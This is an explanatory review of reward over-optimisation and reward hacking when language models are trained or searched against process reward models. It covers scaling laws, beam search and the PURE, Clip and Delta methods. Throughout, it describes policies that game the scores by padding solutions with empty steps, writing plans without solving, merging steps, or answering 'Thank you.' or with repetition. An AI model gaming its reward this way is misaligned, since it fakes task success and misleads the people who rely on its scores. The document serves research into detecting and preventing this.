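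To explain the difference, the researchers averaged the true advantage, computed with the exact checker, over the outputs that contained a given trigger phrase. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if the phrase tended to appear in worse-than-average solutions, and to a plateau in accuracy if it tended to appear in better ones. Less common phrases that went with bad solutions usually faded, because the policy learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrases. The tested phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's outputs, so the test is weak evidence about exploits that start at one in 10,000.

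Training went worse when the checker accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, than when it accepted both, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start. The difference was especially large for the 7-billion-parameter model, and probably arose because the one-sided reward taught the policy to over- or underestimate. These experiments used simple arithmetic and rewarded the final answer, so they show that a systematic error can make training worse, but not how often a PRM makes one.

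Not every systematic error causes this much damage. Gupta and Joshi list a run in which weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems essentially unchanged. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also studies weak tests and finds that three unrelated base models wrote the same characteristic wrong programs before any training. The tests rewarded mistakes the policy already made, so it did not have to invent an exploit.

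A scorer can also become less accurate because the policy improves. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model that checked solutions without a reference answer rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) likewise reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, and recommends measuring error rates again whenever the generator changes, which happens at every update during reinforcement learning.

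### The over-optimisation laws of 2022

The standard measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more evaluations than people could provide, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. Every reward model gave one score to a whole response, so the results concern outcome reward models in a synthetic setup, not PRMs.

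The researchers measured optimisation by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit and $\beta$ the harm that grows with optimisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak.

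| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold-score gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. Selection multiplies that output's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

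$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| $N$ | KL | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 | 2.44 |

Increasing $N$ from 16 to 1,024 less than doubles $d$, but if the gold score peaked at $N = 16$, the formula predicts that only 36% of the peak gain would remain at $N = 1{,}024$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$ and found that it still predicted the gold score well.

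One prompt asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer described a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, so gold scores for a single question do not follow the smooth average curve.

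Larger proxies were safer to optimise. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ worked for every size, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

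A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, although the researchers warned that this result may depend on their training settings. They also warned against using KL distance to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-N for the same improvement.

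Random noise in the scores cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. The expected true score of an output with proxy score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true score and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is real. Such error makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall they observed mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" stops holding.

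Later papers extend these laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL budget. Continued improvement therefore requires both more data and more optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the data-imposed limit by only about 41%.

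As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an over-optimisation law for PRMs, with fitted coefficients that would predict where a PRM's peak lies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, but the evidence for PRMs consists of individual experiments with selection, search and training.

### Selection and search against a PRM

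Beam search uses a PRM while the policy is still writing. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that works as follows.

1. The policy writes $N$ candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best $N/M$.
3. The policy writes $M$ continuations of each survivor, which brings the total back to $N$.
4. The search repeats the scoring and the continuation until the solutions are complete or it reaches 40 rounds.

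This puts much more pressure on the PRM than best-of-N does. With $M = 4$, the search keeps the highest-scoring quarter of the candidates at each step. In an idealised search with a very large number of candidates, ten such steps would select about one path in a million ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$). Each round also favours steps that the PRM overrates. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses this bias and treats best-of-N as the special case in which the search selects only once.

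Snell and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2-S* model on 500 MATH problems. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but it was easy to exploit even with best-of-N, possibly because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset. So they switched to a PRM trained on continuations sampled from their own model. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but with larger budgets, up to 256 solutions per problem, its advantage shrank and it often did worse than best-of-N.

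The results depended on how hard a problem was for the model. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five groups by the model's success rate. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. Neither method helped much in the hardest group. They suggest that the PRM is mostly right on easy problems, so more search mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder problems, the policy rarely finds a correct solution on its own, so even imperfect guidance is useful.

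Some of the solutions the search favoured ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. A third method, lookahead search, let the policy write up to three further steps before the PRM scored a candidate. It generally did worst for the same amount of computation, even though looking ahead should give better estimates. Snell and colleagues attribute this to exploitation of the PRM, though the computation used for the extra steps also left lookahead search with fewer candidates.

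*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern with other models. With a single sample, PRM-guided search outperformed unguided sampling by more than 20%, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. Search guided by a model that predicts the final outcome fell behind unguided sampling at four samples and was about 20% behind at 32.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, compared several reward models trained on the same Math-Shepherd data. Their method, conditional reward modelling, estimates the chance that each step is wrong, given that the earlier steps were correct. The table shows the method's best-of-N accuracy on MATH problems with a 3-billion-parameter policy. An implicit PRM derives its step scores from a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

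| Reward model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 51.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| Standard PRM | 54.2 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| Implicit PRM | 52.4 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 53.0 |
| Conditional reward model | 53.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Conditional, not trained to locate the first error | 47.0 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 39.2 | 38.2 |

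Most rows are nearly flat, and one point is only five of the 500 problems. In the last row, however, accuracy falls by 8.8 points as $N$ grows. For that version, the researchers removed the part of training that rewards the model for finding the first wrong step. Restoring it for 10% of the relevant data raised accuracy at $N = 128$ from 38.2% to 47.6%, although accuracy still fell as $N$ grew.

Beam search with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy produced clearer declines:

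| Reward model | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 38.1 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| Standard PRM | 37.9 | 39.7 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Implicit PRM | 37.1 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| Conditional reward model | 40.2 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 41.0 |

The implicit PRM fell 4.6 points from its best result, and even the conditional model fell about one. But with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy specialised in mathematics, the standard PRM improved from 51.8% to 58.0% over the same range, and the conditional model from 54.1% to 63.0%. The policy, as well as the reward model, therefore affects where the peak lies and whether a search reaches it.

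### Training an agent against a PRM

The closest PRM counterpart to Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curves is in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025). Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to do household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each turn, the model types a command and the game reports what happens. The PRM, trained on 10,000 earlier attempts, scored each turn by estimating the chance of eventual success. The game determined whether the task was complete, so Choudhury could compare the PRM's scores with real success.

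At first, the success rate and the average PRM score on validation tasks both rose. After about 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the PRM score kept increasing. A KL penalty that kept the policy close to its predecessor did not prevent the decline.

Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success. He trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, expecting their scores to diverge once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all the scores kept rising. The PRMs probably shared weaknesses because he had trained them on similar attempts at the same tasks.

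The experiment covers one game and one small model, and Choudhury did not fit a formula to the curve. In mathematics, the outcome also depends on how the algorithm combines the step scores. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a policy trained on the sum of the scores learned to write more steps about how to approach a problem and fewer that tried to solve it.

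## How can the way step scores are combined reward a wrong solution?

A PRM scores each step of a solution, and the trainer has to choose how to combine the scores. The common rules are to add them, average them or keep only the lowest. Suppose three solutions to the same problem receive the scores below. One is wrong because of its last step, one is correct, and one consists of ten harmless remarks, such as "Let us read the question carefully", and never gives an answer.

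| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Correct | 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.45 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Empty | 0.95 on each of ten steps | 9.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All three rules rank the empty solution highest, followed by the correct one and then the wrong one. Each empty remark scores higher than the best step of the correct solution, so switching between these rules doesn't help. The trainer would have to penalise length or check that the solution contains an answer.

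The rules differ in how much padding a policy must add for the wrong solution to outscore the correct one. Under the sum, two extra remarks scored at 0.95 each are enough, because they raise the wrong solution's score to 3.70. Under the mean, the policy needs ten such remarks, which raise the score to 0.869, against 0.863 for the correct solution. The minimum stays at 0.10 however many remarks the policy adds, so the policy gains nothing by hiding a bad step among good ones. It still gains by leaving out the risky steps and writing only remarks.

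### Padding under a summed reward

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. If the PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, every additional step raises the total, even one that the PRM rates as almost certainly bad.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented how a policy responds to this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. (This is a different Gao from the first author of the 2022 over-optimisation laws.) They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on mathematics problems. The reward was 5 points for a correct final answer plus the PRM score of each step. The PRM had learned from hard labels based on eight sampled continuations per step.

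The solutions grew much longer and split into many more steps. One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained policy wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The PRM scored these five steps between 0.93 and 0.98, although the policy had done none of what they describe. The policy then wrote steps containing only a single word or an emoji. These scored as low as 0.12 but still added to the total. The return reached 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

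The researchers also padded correct solutions by hand, either adding lines such as "Step done." to the end or repeating a middle step. Both changes raised the summed return far above that of the original. The PRM therefore overrated this kind of text whether a person or a model wrote it, and a model in training only had to start producing it to earn the higher return.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections, which both limit the total that a solution can collect. Write $r_k$ for the PRM's score of step $k$ in a solution with $K$ steps. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything positive that remains:

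$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step above the threshold earns nothing and a step below it costs something, so padding can at best be free. *Delta* replaces each score with its difference from the next one:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

It ignores the score of the last step, because the answer check already covers it. When the algorithm adds these rewards from step $k$ onwards, all the intermediate scores cancel:

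$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \cdots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

This is a telescoping sum, so each step before the last has a return equal to its own score plus the reward for the answer. Later steps cannot add to that return. The PRM contributes at most 1 point to the whole solution, however long it is.

With both corrections, the empty solution in the opening table still scores slightly higher than the correct one. With a threshold of 0.85, Clip gives the wrong solution −0.80, the correct one −0.05 and the empty one 0. Delta gives them 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. The empty solution's lead is now only a fraction of a point, so the 5 points for a correct answer easily outweigh it. The corrections work because an answer check mostly determines the ranking, not because the PRM judges these solutions any better, so they cannot replace that check.

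The table shows accuracy on MATH after training the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer check only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| With summed PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
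| With normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| With normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Summed PRM scores cut greedy accuracy by more than half within the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), even with an answer check in the reward and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. The corrections prevented this collapse, but the corrected PRM rewards added little beyond the answer check. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, combining Clip and Delta improved MATH accuracy over the answer check alone by an average of 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling. For one of the six, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, greedy accuracy was lower with the PRM than without it.

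### Centring and averaging

The normalised scores in the table follow the method in *DeepSeekMath*, which subtracts the average step score from each step's score before adding them. This ought to help, because an extra step no longer raises the total automatically. *ProRL* (2026) explains the reasoning for a different task, recommending a sequence of items to a user. If steps earn a positive reward on average, a longer sequence has a higher expected total, so a model can raise its reward just by extending the sequence. *ProRL* subtracts one global average from every step's reward, so an average extra step adds nothing to the total.

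Subtracting the average score from each step still leaves a positive reward for any step that scores above it. The 17 steps in the opening table average 0.868. After subtraction, the totals are −0.80 for the wrong solution, −0.02 for the correct one and 0.82 for the empty one. A policy that can produce easy, high-scoring remarks at will can therefore still raise its total by padding, which may be why the normalised scores worked for two epochs and then failed. Gao and colleagues report the instability but don't identify its cause.

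Averaging removes the dependence on length more directly. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate a computer, averages the step scores so that a run earns nothing extra for being longer. All the steps in a run then share a single advantage, so the algorithm can no longer use the scores to determine which step to reinforce. Padding can also still raise the average. In the padding experiment by Gao and colleagues, dividing the scores by the number of steps stopped some forms of padding, but a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough still scored higher than the original.

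Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared the mean and the minimum of the step scores as training rewards, keeping everything else the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, without using the correct answers, and a medical PRM of the same size scored each step. With the mean as the reward, the PRM score climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points lower than before training. With the minimum, the score levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. They attribute the failure of the mean to dilution, in which extra high-scoring steps make up for a flawed one.

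The method also includes a format guard, which sets the reward to zero if a program cannot extract an answer from the solution. The empty solution in the opening table would have received zero. But the guard only checks that an answer is present, so on a question with five options, a policy could pass by writing ten harmless remarks and adding a letter. The comparison covers one model and one set of questions, and it doesn't show whether the policy would have learned to do this in a longer run.

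### Taking the minimum

*Stop Summation* (NeurIPS 2025) makes the most detailed case for judging a solution by its lowest step score. Developers commonly do this when they use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, but when they train on the same PRM, they add the step scores up. According to the paper, this mismatch is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training as well.

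Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps. PURE defines the return of step $t$ as

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, because each of them helped to lead the policy there. Later steps receive nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers keep the ordinary sum and change the scores that go into it:

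$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-r_j/T)} \cdot r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Here the lowest score gets the largest weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how much larger that weight is than the others. As $T$ approaches zero, the weight on the lowest score approaches 1, the other weights approach zero, and the sum approaches the minimum score.

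The wrong solution in the opening table has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Its transformed scores add up to 0.46 at $T = 1$ and to 0.10 at $T = 0.1$, the value used in training. If several scores are close together, the formula behaves more like an average. The correct solution gets 0.84 at $T = 0.1$, slightly more than its minimum of 0.80.

*Stop Summation* illustrates the difference with an example from training about rotating a complex number. In the first three steps, the model discusses how to approach the problem. It attempts a solution in the next six and makes its first mistake in step five. This PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The table lists the scores and the resulting returns, excluding the baseline and the KL penalty. The last column applies the formula at the temperature used in training.

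| Step | PRM score | Return, sum | Return, softmax, $T = 1$ | Return, softmax, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
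| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When the step scores are summed, the planning steps receive large positive returns even though the solution is wrong. The policy therefore learns to plan more and to avoid steps where it might make a mistake. With the softmax at $T = 1$, every return is negative and the mistake in step five receives the most negative one, which the paper presents as a more sensible distribution of credit. At the temperature used in training, however, the first five steps all receive −0.66, so the sound planning steps are penalized as much as the mistake. This is close to an answer check, which lowers the probability of the whole wrong solution. The minimum is safer than the sum partly because it uses less of the information in the step scores.

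### Collapse at step 25, hacking at step 270

The researchers trained their PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It did well for its size on the usual tests, with an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench. On MATH, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.6% by selecting among 1,024 solutions. It was weak in PRMBench's simplicity category, scoring 52.2, compared with 70.2 for soundness.

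They then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty, with eight solutions per problem and a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). They trained each policy in three ways: with only PRM scores, with only checks against known answers, and with a mix that used PRM scores on all the problems and added answer checks on a tenth of them (about 800).

When step scores were summed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25 in both the PRM-only and mixed versions. By step 80, its average over five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. In *Logs of PURE*, the researchers' published training records, the summed run's PRM reward was rising by step 300 while the share of correct answers approached zero.

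Taking the minimum of the step scores kept training stable for more than 200 steps. In the PRM-only version, hacking began at step 270, when the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM reward rose. The researchers saw hacking in all their PRM-only experiments and concluded that taking the minimum only delays it. They noticed the drop because they tracked the share of correct answers without using it for training. Without an answer key, they would have seen the reward rise with no sign of a problem.

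Summing step scores does not always lead to collapse. Wang and colleagues had already improved two models with a PRM reward at the end of every step. The PURE training records also include a summed run that stayed stable when all 8,000 problems had answer checks. It averaged 51.2% on the five tests, compared with 50.9% for the minimum with the same number of answer checks. The choice between sum and minimum therefore mattered a great deal when few problems had answer checks, but apparently made no difference when all of them did.

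### Three exploits and their causes

Summing the step scores produced policies that write plans but never solve the problem. One problem was to find the value of $1/\cos^2 10° + 1/\sin^2 20° + 1/\sin^2 40°$, which is 12. The policy wrote seven steps with headings, proposing to rewrite the terms, use multiple-angle identities and add up the results, but it never put in a number. The PRM scores such steps highly, and the sum turns a moderate difference in score into a large difference in return. The researchers add that a policy can also learn useful habits this way, such as checking its work or backtracking when an approach fails.

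Other policies wrote the entire solution as one step because of the choice of baseline. An early version of PURE used the average reward per step in the group's other solutions as the baseline and subtracted it from the reward for every step. Suppose that average is 0.2, and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8. A solution with four steps loses 0.8 and ends at 0, while one with a single step loses 0.2 and ends at 0.6. The policy therefore learned to avoid the blank line that marks the end of a step.

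In the published example, the policy tries to find the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It places the corners so that the third side has the wrong length and gets $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. Because the solution has no blank lines, the PRM can only score it as a whole. The researchers removed the incentive to write solutions this way by using a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues later saw policies split or merge steps in similar ways under a generative PRM.

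The PRM-only runs ended because the policy learned to answer problems with irrelevant text, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing, and the PRM rewarded these responses. This PRM is causal: it processes text from left to right, so a step's score cannot depend on what follows. A harmless opening line gets the same score whether a full solution follows or the text stops there.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score favors short texts like a greeting, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each honest step has a 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has only a 60% chance of avoiding one. A greeting that the PRM always scores highly doesn't have this risk.

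*Stop Summation* probably overstates the problem when it calls this exploit inevitable with current discriminative PRMs. A causal model has no access to later text, but its input can include a marker that the text has ended. A PRM trained on unfinished solutions with such a marker could give them a low score at that point. The format guard used by Fan and colleagues is simpler and gives zero to "Thank you." without any change to the PRM. PURE had no reward or penalty for format, so its experiments don't show how long taking the minimum step score would keep working with a guard in place.

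### Repetitive answers that the checker accepted

The mixed version also collapsed in one run, in which the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM scores while training Qwen2.5-7B. Up to step 360, all the long, repetitive solutions had wrong answers, and training continued normally. At step 361, the checker accepted the answers of some long, repetitive solutions for the first time. Some ran until they hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. By step 365, after five updates, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

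The answer check gave these solutions the full reward, so the algorithm reinforced thousands of repeated tokens at once. The PRM didn't score the repetition low, which the researchers attribute to the absence of such text from its training data. They measured how much of each solution recurred word for word and gave repetitive solutions a reward of 0 instead of 1. This helped little, because the policy began to repeat itself with near-synonyms that the measure missed.

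The timing fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it. Repetitive correct solutions could also be an early symptom of a collapse with another cause, and the failed repair fits both explanations. Either way, the run shows that checking answers on some of the problems doesn't prevent badly written solutions, because a correct answer earned its point even when most of the text around it was useless.

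### How much of the improvement is real?

*Stop Summation* reports as its main result that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% with the mixed reward and 48.3% with answer checks alone. Most of that gap comes from AMC23, a test drawn from a math competition. Scores on AMC23 move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests it has 40 questions. The mixed version scored 82.5% on it and the other two versions scored 60%, a difference of nine questions. The next table gives the averages with and without AMC23, calculated from the individual test scores.

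| Starting model | Tests | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All five | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Without AMC23 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without AMC23 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | All five | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
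| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Without AMC23 | 31.9 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 |

For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the three versions score almost the same without AMC23. The paper reports a PRM-only average of 49.3 for this model, but the test scores it lists average 48.3, so PRM-only's small lead over answer checks also disappears.

The mixed reward looks better on the other two models, where it still leads by at least 2.5 points when AMC23 is excluded. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less certain because the same five scores listed for its PRM-only version also appear in a comparison of temperatures, where they are labeled as the mixed version's. One of the two labels is probably wrong.

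The researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps, and each of these scores comes from the best one. Picking the best of ten or more checkpoints raises every score a little. It also hides the hacking, since a PRM-only run that fails at step 270 still has good checkpoints from before the failure. The results show what a PRM can achieve if someone stops training in time, and deciding when to stop requires problems with known answers.

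The temperature comparison gives some idea of the noise. The average was 45.6% at $T = 0.1$ and 42.8% at both $T = 0.01$, the setting closest to a true minimum, and $T = 1$, the setting closest to a mean. AMC23 and AIME24, another small competition test, account for most of the gap between 0.01 and 0.1.

The number of known answers made less difference than the headline result suggests. According to the training records, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% with 80 known answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000. Without AMC23, the averages are 44.1%, 46.0% and 45.6%. This supports the claim that a few hundred known answers can help a lot alongside a PRM, but not that 10% is the best share.

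The evidence for the claim about speed is stronger. The versions with PRM scores reached a given accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, in about 30% of the training steps needed with answer checks alone. A PRM may be more useful for speeding up a policy's training than for raising its final accuracy.

### Weighing step scores against the outcome

When a reward combines step scores with an outcome score, their relative weight also matters. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos, with an LLM judge scoring each turn and a separate reward for the finished result. With a fixed weight on the turn scores, those scores kept rising while the outcome reward began to fall after update 30. These agents did worse than agents trained on outcomes alone on every type of task except Fine Cut.

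The judge rewarded inspecting the footage, reasoning and reflecting, which are useful in moderation. The paper suggests that the agents overdid them and used up their limited turns. Lowering the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept their guidance early in training and then rewarded only the outcome. On Fine Cut, this schedule improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes alone.

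*SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies its components instead of adding them. Its score for the reasoning process is

$$Q = S_u \cdot \prod_{k} (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \ln(N + 1)}$$

Here $S_u$ rewards a high density of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of steps with the $k$-th of four undesirable labels, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that label lowers the score. The last factor lowers the score slowly as the length $N$ grows. If the factors were added, a bonus for brevity could make up for poor reasoning. Because they are multiplied, a short response scores well only if $S_u is also high, so "Thank you." should score close to zero. This only works if useful steps are labelled correctly, and a policy that learns to make empty steps look useful would still raise $S_u$.

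## Does a policy trained on step scores learn better reasoning or only better-scoring text?

A rising PRM score can mean that the policy reasons better or that it has learned to write text the PRM overrates. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried to distinguish the two by testing openly available PRMs under increasing pressure. They first edited existing solutions, then searched for text that raises scores, and finally trained policies on the scores.

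The experiments used two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The Skywork PRMs estimate value, the chance of reaching the right answer, so the last step's score served as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen PRM assesses correctness by looking for the first error, so the lowest step score was used instead.

### Edited solutions

GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits changed only the wording, which should not affect the score. The other four removed the question, swapped it for an unrelated one, changed its numbers, or added an unfounded assumption to the solution. In one example, the edited question puts a man's workplace 8 miles away instead of 3, but the solution still uses 3. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

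| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Neither PRM's scores changed much when the wording changed. The real effect may be slightly larger, because the researchers checked edits by hand only if the score had moved by more than 0.5, so they were more likely to discard a bad edit that changed the score than one that didn't.

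A PRM can reward a policy for adding redundant steps even if rephrasing a step doesn't change its score. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant restatements and checks into solutions without changing the answer. The Qwen PRM's score rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases.

*Reward Under Attack* reports conflicting results for unrelated questions. In its main text and plots, the Skywork PRM reliably penalised the mismatch, with the distribution of score changes peaking at about −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly kept its high scores. In the appendix table, the Qwen PRM reacts more strongly than the Skywork PRM. The spread of the scores can't explain the conflict, because the table gives the Skywork changes a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of them can be −0.8 or lower. The study therefore doesn't settle which PRM is better at detecting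 a mismatched question.

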